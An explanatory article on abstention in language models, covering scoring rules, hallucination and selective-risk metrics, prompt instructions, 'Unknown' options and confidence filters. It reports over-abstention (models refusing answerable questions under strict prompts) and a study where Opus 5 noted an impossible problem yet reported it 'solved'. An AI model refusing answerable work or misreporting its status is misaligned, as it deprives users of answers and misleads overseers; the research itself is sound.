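# Prompted and trained abstention in language models

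## What abstention is and how it is scored

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. When asked for a fact it lacks, a model often gives a fluent, specific and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. Abstention is when the model instead declines to answer, most simply by saying "I don't know", because the answer is unknown, uncertain or unsupported by the material it was given.

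*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query. It treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial cases, such as when a model says it doesn't know but guesses anyway. The definition also covers refusals of harmful requests, which depend on value judgements. Abstention for lack of knowledge depends more narrowly on whether the model, or the system around it, can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

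Abstention can be built into the prompt, the model's weights, or a step after the answer. In prompted abstention, a developer adds an instruction ("say so if you are unsure"), an extra answer option, or a few worked examples to the prompt, and leaves the weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged. In trained abstention, the developer changes the weights through fine-tuning, a further round of training that uses questions labeled "I don't know", pairs of better and worse replies, or a reward for admitting ignorance. With a confidence filter, the model answers every question, a separate step computes a confidence score for each answer, and the system withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. This changes neither the prompt nor the weights. A developer can combine all three methods.

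Wen and colleagues looked for work on abstention during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, and found none. Almost all the work they survey concerns what developers do to a model afterwards.

### Unknown to the model, or unknown to anyone

Some questions have a correct answer that a particular model lacks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

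Other questions have no answer. The wording may be ambiguous, the user may have left out necessary context, or the question may ask for something that no human or model could know. Wen and colleagues separate the two situations formally, using one function to score the answerability of the query alone and another to score the model's confidence in a particular response. They also say that confidence is a poor way to judge answerability.

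Unanswerable questions are the same for every model, so one set of labels works for all of them, and a model could learn to recognise such questions from their wording. Whether a model knows the answer to an answerable question varies, so a label that is right for one model may be wrong for another. For example, "I don't know" may be the right response from a small model when a large one should answer. A model could therefore become very good at spotting unanswerable questions and still make up facts it doesn't know, such as a person's date of birth.

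### Why models guess by default

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In pretraining, the problem is facts that follow no pattern. A model can infer a lot about spelling from examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. They prove that for such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This bound applies to models that fit the distribution of their training text well. It does not make hallucination inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

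Later training could in principle teach that habit, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (software repairs), nine mark each response right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, and an admission of ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains errors.

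Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. If two models are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will rank higher on all nine benchmarks. Giving the models a search engine does not change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search returns nothing.

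The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the guessing in real models it explains, because Kalai and colleagues offer no experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of marking. They reprint plots for OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning (training by reward) but matched less well afterwards. That fits their account, though other features of the later training could have had the same effect.

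### When an answer is worth giving

The remedy is to make abstention worth something. Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining, with *t* somewhere between 0 and 1. Answering then has an expected score of

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

and abstaining has a certain score of *t*. The model should answer only when *p* > *t*. Ordinary benchmark marking is the case *t* = 0, where any chance at all justifies a guess.

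Examiners more often leave abstention at 0 and subtract a penalty *k* for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* > *k*/(1 + *k*). A threshold of *t* therefore needs a penalty of *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (Kalai and colleagues, who propose this penalty, print 2 for the 0.75 case, but their formula gives 3.) Subtracting *t* from every mark in the first scheme and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the second, so both always rank two models in the same order.

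The right value of *t* depends on the harm a mistake would do, so it should be higher for a question about a drug dose than for one in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues accept that nobody can tailor the penalty to every use. They suggest instead that graders state the threshold in the instructions of existing benchmarks, as some national examinations have told candidates their penalties. They rightly argue that a single model can then be best at every threshold, by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the number in the prompt. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking depends partly on which penalty the grader chose, because harsh penalties favor cautious models and mild ones favor bold models. The proposal assumes that models will act on a threshold they read, which current models do badly.

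### What the measures measure

Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Both measures are needed because a model that answers only its easiest question can have a selective risk of zero and still be useless. Over-abstention is abstaining on questions that the model would have answered correctly. It is hard to measure because an "I don't know" doesn't show what the model would have answered, so an evaluator usually has to run the model again without the option to abstain.

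Two further measures apply to confidence scores. Calibration is how closely the scores match the fraction of answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are correct. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

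A confidence score can be well calibrated and have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives 0.98 to all its correct answers and 0.97 to all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1 but is badly calibrated. The second model is far more useful for a confidence filter, because a developer with some graded answers can set the threshold between 0.97 and 0.98.

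The most commonly reported figure, the hallucination rate, is usually treated with too little care. For now, it means wrong answers divided by all questions. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 60 right, and the developer might then withhold 50 of the answers by some method.

| Method | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
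|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Withhold 50 at random | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20% | 40% |
| Withhold 50, mostly wrong ones | 45 | 5 | 15 | 5% | 10% |

Randomly withholding answers halves the hallucination rate on average, without any information about which answers are wrong. A user who receives an answer is just as likely to be misled as before, and 30 correct answers are lost. A lower hallucination rate alone therefore doesn't show that a method can identify wrong answers. Selective risk does fall in the last row, where the method identifies mistakes.

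OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, with 24% right and 75% wrong. Selective risk is about 54% for the newer model and 76% for the older. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right, compared with the newer model's 22%. The newer model's advantage over random withholding could come from better judgement about what to withhold or from more knowledge. Telling these apart requires a comparison at matched coverage, with both models answering the same share of questions.

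### How often current models guess

The most closely watched figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from case law to programming languages. Models respond without tools or documents, and another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

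The firm calculates its hallucination rate by dividing incorrect answers by all replies that were not correct, including abstentions. This rate is even easier to lower without any judgement about which answers are wrong. In the example above, random withholding would reduce it from 100% (40 out of 40) to 29% (20 out of 70), because the 30 correct answers withheld are added to the denominator. The firm also reports a net score, the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among 36 models at the test's launch in November 2025, since only three scored above zero.

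The test's system prompt tells the model to be clear if it does not know the answer or needs more context, and adds that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It gives no threshold. The scores therefore measure prompted abstention, on top of whatever abstention each developer has trained in, rather than default behaviour, and the same models might well guess more in an ordinary conversation. In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had dropped questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and repaired ambiguous ones. It announced no change to the prompt, so the autumn 2026 figures most likely reflect prompted behaviour too.

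Hallucination rates vary widely between models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard in early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. Later that month OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, although Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second among all models for accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led the early-November table on accuracy, with 68% of questions right. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of nearly 70% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

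By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 corresponds to about 59% right answers and 5% wrong ones. Excluding partly correct answers, its selective risk is about 7%, against 24% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 gives roughly 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is preferable only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold below roughly one third.

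A low hallucination rate can also make a weak model look better than it is. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had a rate of 81%, and Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the more reliable models. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, while GPT-5 got 39%. Haiku abstained far more often, but when it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5 (about 58% of the time, compared with 56%).

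A fall in the rate is more persuasive when the model gives no fewer correct answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate on the older question set dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Withholding answers at random cannot lower a single model's rate without lowering its accuracy, though Astra may also have known more to begin with.

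## Instructions, answer options and examples in the prompt

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to tell it that it may. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a study of models trained to forget certain material, uses this instruction: "If you don't know the answer or are not confident, please refuse to answer." *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one for the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's question: "If the answer is unknown, state that you do not know". Artificial Analysis uses a similar prompt.

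An instruction that allows the model to answer "I don't know" also implies that some questions may warrant that reply, but it gives no new information about which ones. Its usefulness therefore depends on whether the added abstentions replace wrong answers or right ones.

### Stricter wording

The fullest comparison of prompt wordings is now dated, since its models are from 2023 and 2024. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues built a test of 2,900 multiple-choice questions for *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024). They took 1,000 from MMLU (a set of exam questions) and 1,000 from Pop-QA (simple facts about named people and works), and wrote 900 on Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, they replaced the correct option with a wrong one, making "I Don't Know/None of the above"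 the right choice.

They asked each question with three different endings. The standard ending only shows the extra option. The "abstain" clause warns of "extreme negative impacts" from wrong answers and tells the model to pick the extra option "if you have the slightest suspicion that you might be unaware of the answer". The "extreme abstain" clause adds emotional pressure ("I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system") and tells the model to answer only when it is "super confident". They combined each ending with three task prompts: a plain one, one that requests a confidence score, and one that requests step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought).

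The table gives MMLU results for the strongest and smallest of the six models. Madhusudhan and colleagues report how often each model abstained overall and on the unanswerable half of the questions, and the rate on the answerable half is found by subtraction.

| Model and prompt | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Right on answerable | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain, no clause | 26% | 2% | 77% | 55% |
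| GPT-4 Turbo, plain, abstain | 39% | 3% | 75% | 53% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, plain, extreme | 44% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning, no clause | 39% | 4% | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning, abstain | 59% | 8% | 79% | 40% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning, extreme | 57% | 12% | 76% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B, plain, no clause | 19% | 9% | 47% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B, plain, abstain | 71% | 57% | 27% | 63% |
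| Mistral 7B, plain, extreme | 30% | 22% | 45% | 70% |

Selective risk is high throughout because half the questions have no correct option. With the abstain clause, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention rate rose by 13 points on the unanswerable questions and hardly at all on the answerable ones. Mistral 7B's rose by 53 points on the unanswerable questions but also by 48 points on the answerable ones, and it lost 20 points of correct answers. The clause made GPT-4 Turbo slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of question, but mostly made Mistral 7B abstain more on both.

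The extreme clause often led to less abstention than the abstain clause. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 2.4% of unanswerable questions with no clause, 9.2% with the abstain clause and 1.6% with the extreme one. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that the longer text was too complex for smaller models. The wording may be a simpler explanation. "The slightest suspicion" is a lower bar for abstaining than being "unsure", so the milder-sounding clause calls for more abstention.

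Results also depended heavily on the subject. On the simple facts of Pop-QA, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 98% of unanswerable questions with the abstain clause, up from 84% without it, and its correct answers fell by only 4 points. On Carnatic music, it failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions even with the clause.

The test combines "None of the above" and "I don't know" into one option, so these scores are a limited measure of ignorance. A model may choose that option because it has worked out the answer and found that it isn't listed, or because it can't answer the question. Much of the improvement on Pop-QA could come from models getting better at checking the listed answers.

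### Asking for confidence or reasoning first

In the confidence version, the model gave its answer with a score from 1 ("Least Confident") to 5 ("Extremely Confident"), and Madhusudhan and colleagues counted any answer scored 3 or less as an abstention. They chose that cut-off because it gave the best results. Even so, the scores did not consistently beat the plain prompt. With no clause, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on 31% of unanswerable MMLU questions, up from 26%, but its share of correct answers fell by about 3 points.

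Step-by-step reasoning did better. In the table, GPT-4 Turbo abstained on more of the unanswerable questions when it reasoned step by step, and it also answered more of the answerable ones correctly (81% against 77%). Some of the fall in selective risk therefore comes from more accurate answers rather than better abstention.

On Carnatic music the effect was different. With reasoning and no clause, GPT-4 Turbo's abstentions on answerable questions rose from about 8% to 40%. Madhusudhan and colleagues treat this as a drawback, but it is smaller than it seems because most of the added abstentions replaced wrong answers. Correct answers fell from 48% to 40%, while wrong answers to the same questions fell from about 44% to 20%.

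*When Not to Answer* (2024) tested a range of prompts on GPT models with unanswerable maths word problems and found that none significantly changed how often the models abstained. The plain prompt often did better than prompts written to encourage abstention.

### When an instruction makes a model timid

The Mistral result recurs in a much more recent test on images. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) proposes increasing abstention by altering a model's internal activity, and uses an instruction as one of its baselines. The instruction tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if a key object is missing from the image, if the question is incoherent, or if "the answer requires knowledge not present in the image". It ends with "Do not guess or hallucinate an answer."

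Researchers tested the prompt on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, an open model that takes images and text, using UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about pictures. Correct abstention on the unanswerable questions rose from 33% to 94%. Accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 38% to 6%, a loss that a test with only unanswerable questions would have missed.

The same instruction looked more effective on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable visual question with an unsolvable twin. The share of pairs on which the model got both questions right rose from 25% to 38% when the correct option was missing, and from 37% to 51% when the options did not fit the question. It fell from 53% to 52% when the question did not fit the image. Hasanov and colleagues attribute the average gain to "a broad shift towards caution rather than selective abstention". That fits the UNK-VQA result well, but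 it is not quite fair for the first two kinds of pair. A model that merely declined more often would get the solvable questions wrong, and accuracy on those fell by only about 5 points.

On Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, a text version of the instruction raised correct abstention on maths problems from 71% to 82% and lowered accuracy on solvable problems from 71% to 68%, which is a good trade for most purposes. On MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several passages, abstention rose by 8 points and accuracy fell by 12. So a single instruction did severe damage, helped slightly or made little difference, depending on the model and the task. The clause about "knowledge not present in the image" may explain part of the damage on UNK-VQA because, read literally, it could apply to almost any question that needs general knowledge.

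A count of refusals does not show why the model refused, so *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates refusals based on missing visual evidence from other refusals. It also counts how many questions change from a refusal back to an answer under a new instruction.

### The "Unknown" option

A developer can leave out the instruction and add "Unknown" to the list of answers instead. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that much of the resulting abstention is a reaction to the extra option. In the current version, they test three commercial models from 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

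The main experiment uses 1,000 logic puzzles from two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each puzzle gives a set of facts and a conclusion that is provably true or false. When the models had to choose between "True" and "False", they got 79% right on average. When they could also answer "Unknown", they did so 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell to about 60%.

Ling and colleagues then replaced the answer option "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". Abstention stayed within 6.2 points of its former rate, though the change should have removed the effect if the models were responding to the word's meaning. One model's output included the phrase "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it is called, and that models may have learned the surface pattern of abstaining.

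The experiment by Ling and colleagues shows that the third option's label hardly matters, but it doesn't show that models ignore what the option means. The prompt for the third-option versions also asks whether the conclusion is "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain", in FOLIO), and they left that sentence unchanged when they swapped the label. A model that reads three verdicts followed by three labels can easily work out what "Cerulean" stands for.

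Ling and colleagues make a stronger case when they test whether the models could have answered. They took the puzzles on which a model had abstained and made it choose between "True" and "False". The models were right 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, it knew about 32% of the answers it had withheld. Even this figure may be too high, because the follow-up prompt includes an instruction to pay more attention and a statement that the puzzle "can be reasoned out". The results also vary a lot. Ling and colleagues present GPT-5.4-nano, which abstained on 69% of the FLD puzzles, as the clearest single case against genuine uncertainty. But when forced to answer those puzzles, it was right 52.5% of the time, no better than chance, so abstaining was reasonable.

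Accuracy also makes the results look worse than they are, because it counts an abstention as a wrong answer. By their averages, the models gave about 79 right and 21 wrong answers per 100 puzzles without the option, and about 60 right and 6 wrong with it. Selective risk fell from 21% to 9%. Withholding answers at random would have left it at 21%, so the abstentions were better than random. The option removed about 15 wrong answers but also about 20 correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times the reward for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of just under 0.6.

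The difference between question types is the best evidence that something other than uncertainty affects abstention. On four-option exam questions, adding "Unknown" as a fifth option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. GPT-5.4-nano got just 51% of the questions right on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from civil-service exams, yet chose "Unknown" on 6% of them. On the FOLIO puzzles it got 84% right and then abstained on 22%. If abstention depended only on uncertainty, the model should have abstained more often on LogiQA. One likely reason is that "Unknown" is a real answer in a logic puzzle, meaning that the facts don't settle the matter. A model that fails to find a proof may conclude that none exists. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, their explanations attributed it to the puzzle rather than their own ability at least 94.6% of the time.

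Ling and colleagues anticipate the objection that criticising abstention is dangerous, and reply that they oppose only "undifferentiated" abstention. On puzzles whose correct answer is "Unknown", the models chose it 85% of the time, and the researchers say this behaviour should be kept. They advise letting models reason longer and measuring what an uncertainty option does before adding it to a benchmark. They also find that the problem is smaller in larger models. In Google's Gemma family, fine-tuning to follow instructions raised abstention in the small models and made little difference in the two largest.

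The exact figures warrant some caution. Ling and colleagues say in a late note that the commercial models ran on a partner company's own servers and performed very differently from the public versions.

### Impossible engineering problems, with and without a scoring rule

Newer and stronger models do better on unanswerable questions, though the wording still matters. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) tested 12 models on two kinds of engineering problem, one about a steel beam that collapses above a certain load and the other about a spinning disk that bursts above a certain speed. Two independent solvers computed each limit. Yang and Wang then set the load or speed a known distance below the limit, which makes the problem solvable, or above it, which makes it impossible. The main set has 38 problems of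 each kind.

The ordinary prompt gives no warning that a problem may be impossible. It asks for several numbers and a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 38 impossible problems and no solvable ones. Opus 5 solved every valid beam but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible ones, and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2. Poor arithmetic cannot explain this, because these models were typically within 0.014% of the collapse load when asked for it alone, and some of the beams they accepted were 30% past collapse. GPT-6-Luna made the opposite error, rejecting 18 of the 38 solvable problems.

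Eight of the models also received a version with a scoring paragraph, which states Kalai and colleagues' penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer and tells the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident. On the disks it worked very well for Opus 4.8, which went from rejecting 5 of the 18 impossible disks to all 18, and for Opus 5, which went from 9 to 18, both without false alarms. Only the Opus 4.8 result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. On the beams the gains varied, and Haiku 5.5, which had rejected no solvable problem before, rejected 16 of the 20 solvable beams.

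The paragraph both penalizes errors and draws attention to the option of declining. Yang and Wang did not test the two separately, so it is hard to say what had the effect. They also tried gentler changes. The ordinary prompt reserves "cannot solve" for cases where the model "cannot give a valid answer". A reworded rule told the model to decline if any requested quantity has no valid value, which raised Opus 5's rejections on the beam problems from 3 of 20 to 10. A separate status for each quantity raised them to 14. Neither change produced a false alarm, but the advantage of separate statuses was not consistent on new problems.

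Asking a narrower question worked far better than any rewording. When asked for full answers under the reworded rule, Opus 5 accepted 21 of 40 new impossible problems. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40, again without rejecting any solvable problems. GPT-6-Luna had rejected at least half of the solvable disks in every full-answer version. With the narrower question, it rejected none of them and 14 of the 20 impossible ones. At least some of the failure therefore comes from how the prompt asks for the answer, since the model can make the judgement when that is all it has to do.

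In 10 of the 21 replies that Opus 5 marked "solved", the text states that the load or speed exceeds the limit. Yang and Wang (2026) found the same pattern in an earlier test, reported in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*. Three recent models together failed to reject 12 impossible problems, and in 11 of those replies the model described the flaw, solved a corrected version and reported the original as solved. Software that reads only the status would not detect the flaw. Yang and Wang then offered four models from one provider the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Rejection rose significantly in three of the four, and the share of valid problems solved fell in three.

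### Worked examples

Few-shot prompting puts worked examples in the prompt, and some of these can end in "I don't know". *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) compared prompts with and without a hint that a question might be unanswerable. The hint was either a line in the instructions or an unanswerable question among the worked examples. Models identified unanswerable questions significantly better with a hint. The results are averages over three sets of examples, which is sensible because the choice of examples can matter a lot.

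Madhusudhan and colleagues tested adding five examples to the prompt on the MMLU questions. With the plain prompt and no abstain clause, the examples raised GPT-4 Turbo's abstention on unanswerable questions from 26% to 34% and its accuracy on answerable ones from 77% to 80%. When the prompt already included reasoning and the abstain clause, GPT-4 Turbo's abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 59%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 55% to 45%. Examples seem to have much the same effect as an instruction, so they add little to a prompt that already has a good one. But this was a small side experiment with two models, and it did not vary how many of the five examples declined to answer.

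The share of examples that end in a refusal should matter, because a model may take the examples as a guide to how often it should decline. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) adjusts how readily a model declines by varying both how strongly the instructions encourage refusal and what proportion of the examples end in "UNANSWERED". A second round forces the model to answer every question it declined. Because the instructions and the examples both change, the design does not isolate the effect of the share of "UNANSWERED" examples. No one seems to have measured the effect of the examples' order. A developer who relies on examples has to find the right mix by testing on graded questions.

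Examples in the prompt have also done worse than training in direct comparisons. In *BARREL* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored lower on accuracy and truthfulness with "I don't know" examples in its prompt than after training with rewards.

### Why developers start with the prompt

Prompting needs no training data, access to the weights or graded answers, though a developer who skips the grading won't know whether the result resembles GPT-4 Turbo's or Mistral 7B's. It works through an API, which companies use to sell access to models whose weights they keep private. Madhusudhan and colleagues designed their test to use only the text that a model returns, because API providers often withhold the probabilities that many confidence scores require. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also found that a carefully written system prompt can increase abstention.

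A prompt is also easy to undo. If an instruction makes a model abstain too often, the developer can delete it and the old behaviour returns with the next question. The same model can have a strict instruction in a medical product and none in a brainstorming tool, and a company can compare ten wordings in an afternoon.

A model trained to abstain may still need an instruction to do so. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* describes a model fine-tuned on data in which half the prompts told it to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Its accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero when that instruction was removed from the test prompts.

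## Confidence filters applied after the answer

A confidence filter scores each answer in a separate step, so it does not rely on the model to follow an instruction. A formula fitted on graded answers turns the score into a probability that the answer is correct. The system shows the answer only if that probability exceeds a threshold, the *t* of the earlier penalty arithmetic. C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that this rule is optimal, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies his work to language models. How well the rule performs depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

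### From score to probability

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, built a typical filter. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer trivia questions, and then asked it in a new prompt whether each answer was correct. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw number called a logit. They took the difference *z* between the logits of "True" and "False". The raw confidence is

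*p*(raw) = σ(*z*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

and the function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The calibrated confidence is

*p* = σ(*αz* + *β*).

Terven and colleagues found *α* and *β* by logistic regression on 500 questions with graded answers. An *α* below 1 pulls extreme scores towards the middle, and *β* shifts all of them up or down.

Suppose a model gives an answer a raw score of 0.95, so *z* = ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94. On the graded questions, this model was right less often than its scores implied, and the regression gave *α* = 0.5 and *β* = −0.625. The calibrated score is then σ(*αz* + *β*) ≈ σ(0.85) ≈ 0.70. With a threshold of 0.75, the filter withholds the answer, though it would have passed on its raw score. An answer from this model would need a raw score of about 0.97 to pass.

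Calibration changes how many answers clear a given threshold, but not how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. As long as *α* is positive, the answers stay in the same order, and in Terven and colleagues' test the AUROC was 0.779 both before and after. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the raw filter released 71% of answers with a selective risk of 36%, and the calibrated filter released 20% with a selective risk of 23%. At 0.85 the calibrated filter released only two answers across 2,000 questions (both were right), because a score that separates answers this weakly almost never justifies 85% confidence.

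A filter calibrated on overly strict grades will also tend to underestimate the model and withhold too many answers. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, they found 40 correct answers that exact matching had marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of case, so this is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

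### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least compute is the mean log-probability, which is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. It works fairly well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that it does much worse when the model writes the answer in its own words. The model divides its probability among "NYC", "New York" and every other phrasing, so a low score may mean only that the wording was unusual.

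Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared confidence scores on three open models and three sets of factual questions, with every filter withholding the same number of answers in each case. On average, 59% of the answers withheld by mean log-probability were wrong, while their other figures imply about 55% for random withholding. One likely reason for the small difference is that the models reasoned step by step first. The final answer then mostly copies a conclusion the model has already reached, so its tokens get high probabilities whether or not it is right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same 8-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode on and off. Higher log-probabilities predicted correct answers with reasoning off and wrong answers with reasoning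 on.

P(True), the score in the example above, is the probability that the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Computing it requires one more short call to the model and access to token probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 75% of the answers withheld using P(True) were wrong, a far higher share than with mean log-probability.

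For verbal confidence, the developer asks the model to state the probability that its answer is right, and the system reads the number from the reply. This method needs only text, so it works with any model, but the stated numbers tend to be too high. Kapoor and colleagues found that verbal confidence ranked answers about as well as some weaker trained scores but stayed badly calibrated even after they rescaled it on held-out data.

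Another family of scores relies on agreement. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and measures how often the answers match. Exact matching fails when the answers are sentences, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each one implies the other. If *p*(*c*) is the share of samples in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

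*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

which is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they scatter.

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token probability of almost 1, which gave no indication that the answer was unreliable. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, so the answer shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 and their entropy was 1.92 bits. Because this exceeded the threshold of 1.34, the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered it correctly.

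Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question. Over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a version of entropy that ignores meaning. The method can make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. When a model gave a launch date sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 85% of the answers that semantic entropy withheld were wrong, the best result of the three scores compared. The drawback is the extra computation, since each question needs about ten extra answers and then a set of comparisons between them.

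A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text) and predicts whether the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression on the final hidden state at the last token of the response, fitted on thousands of graded answers. Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation, but it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models through an API rarely give.

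| Score | Access needed | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | Token probabilities | None |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | One short call, or a few more words |
| Agreement, semantic entropy | Text only | About ten answers, plus comparisons |
| Probe | Hidden states, graded answers | Almost none |
| Fine-tuned estimator | Weights of a scoring model, graded answers | One short call |

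A developer needs some graded answers to turn any of these scores into a probability, and needs them even to compute the last two.

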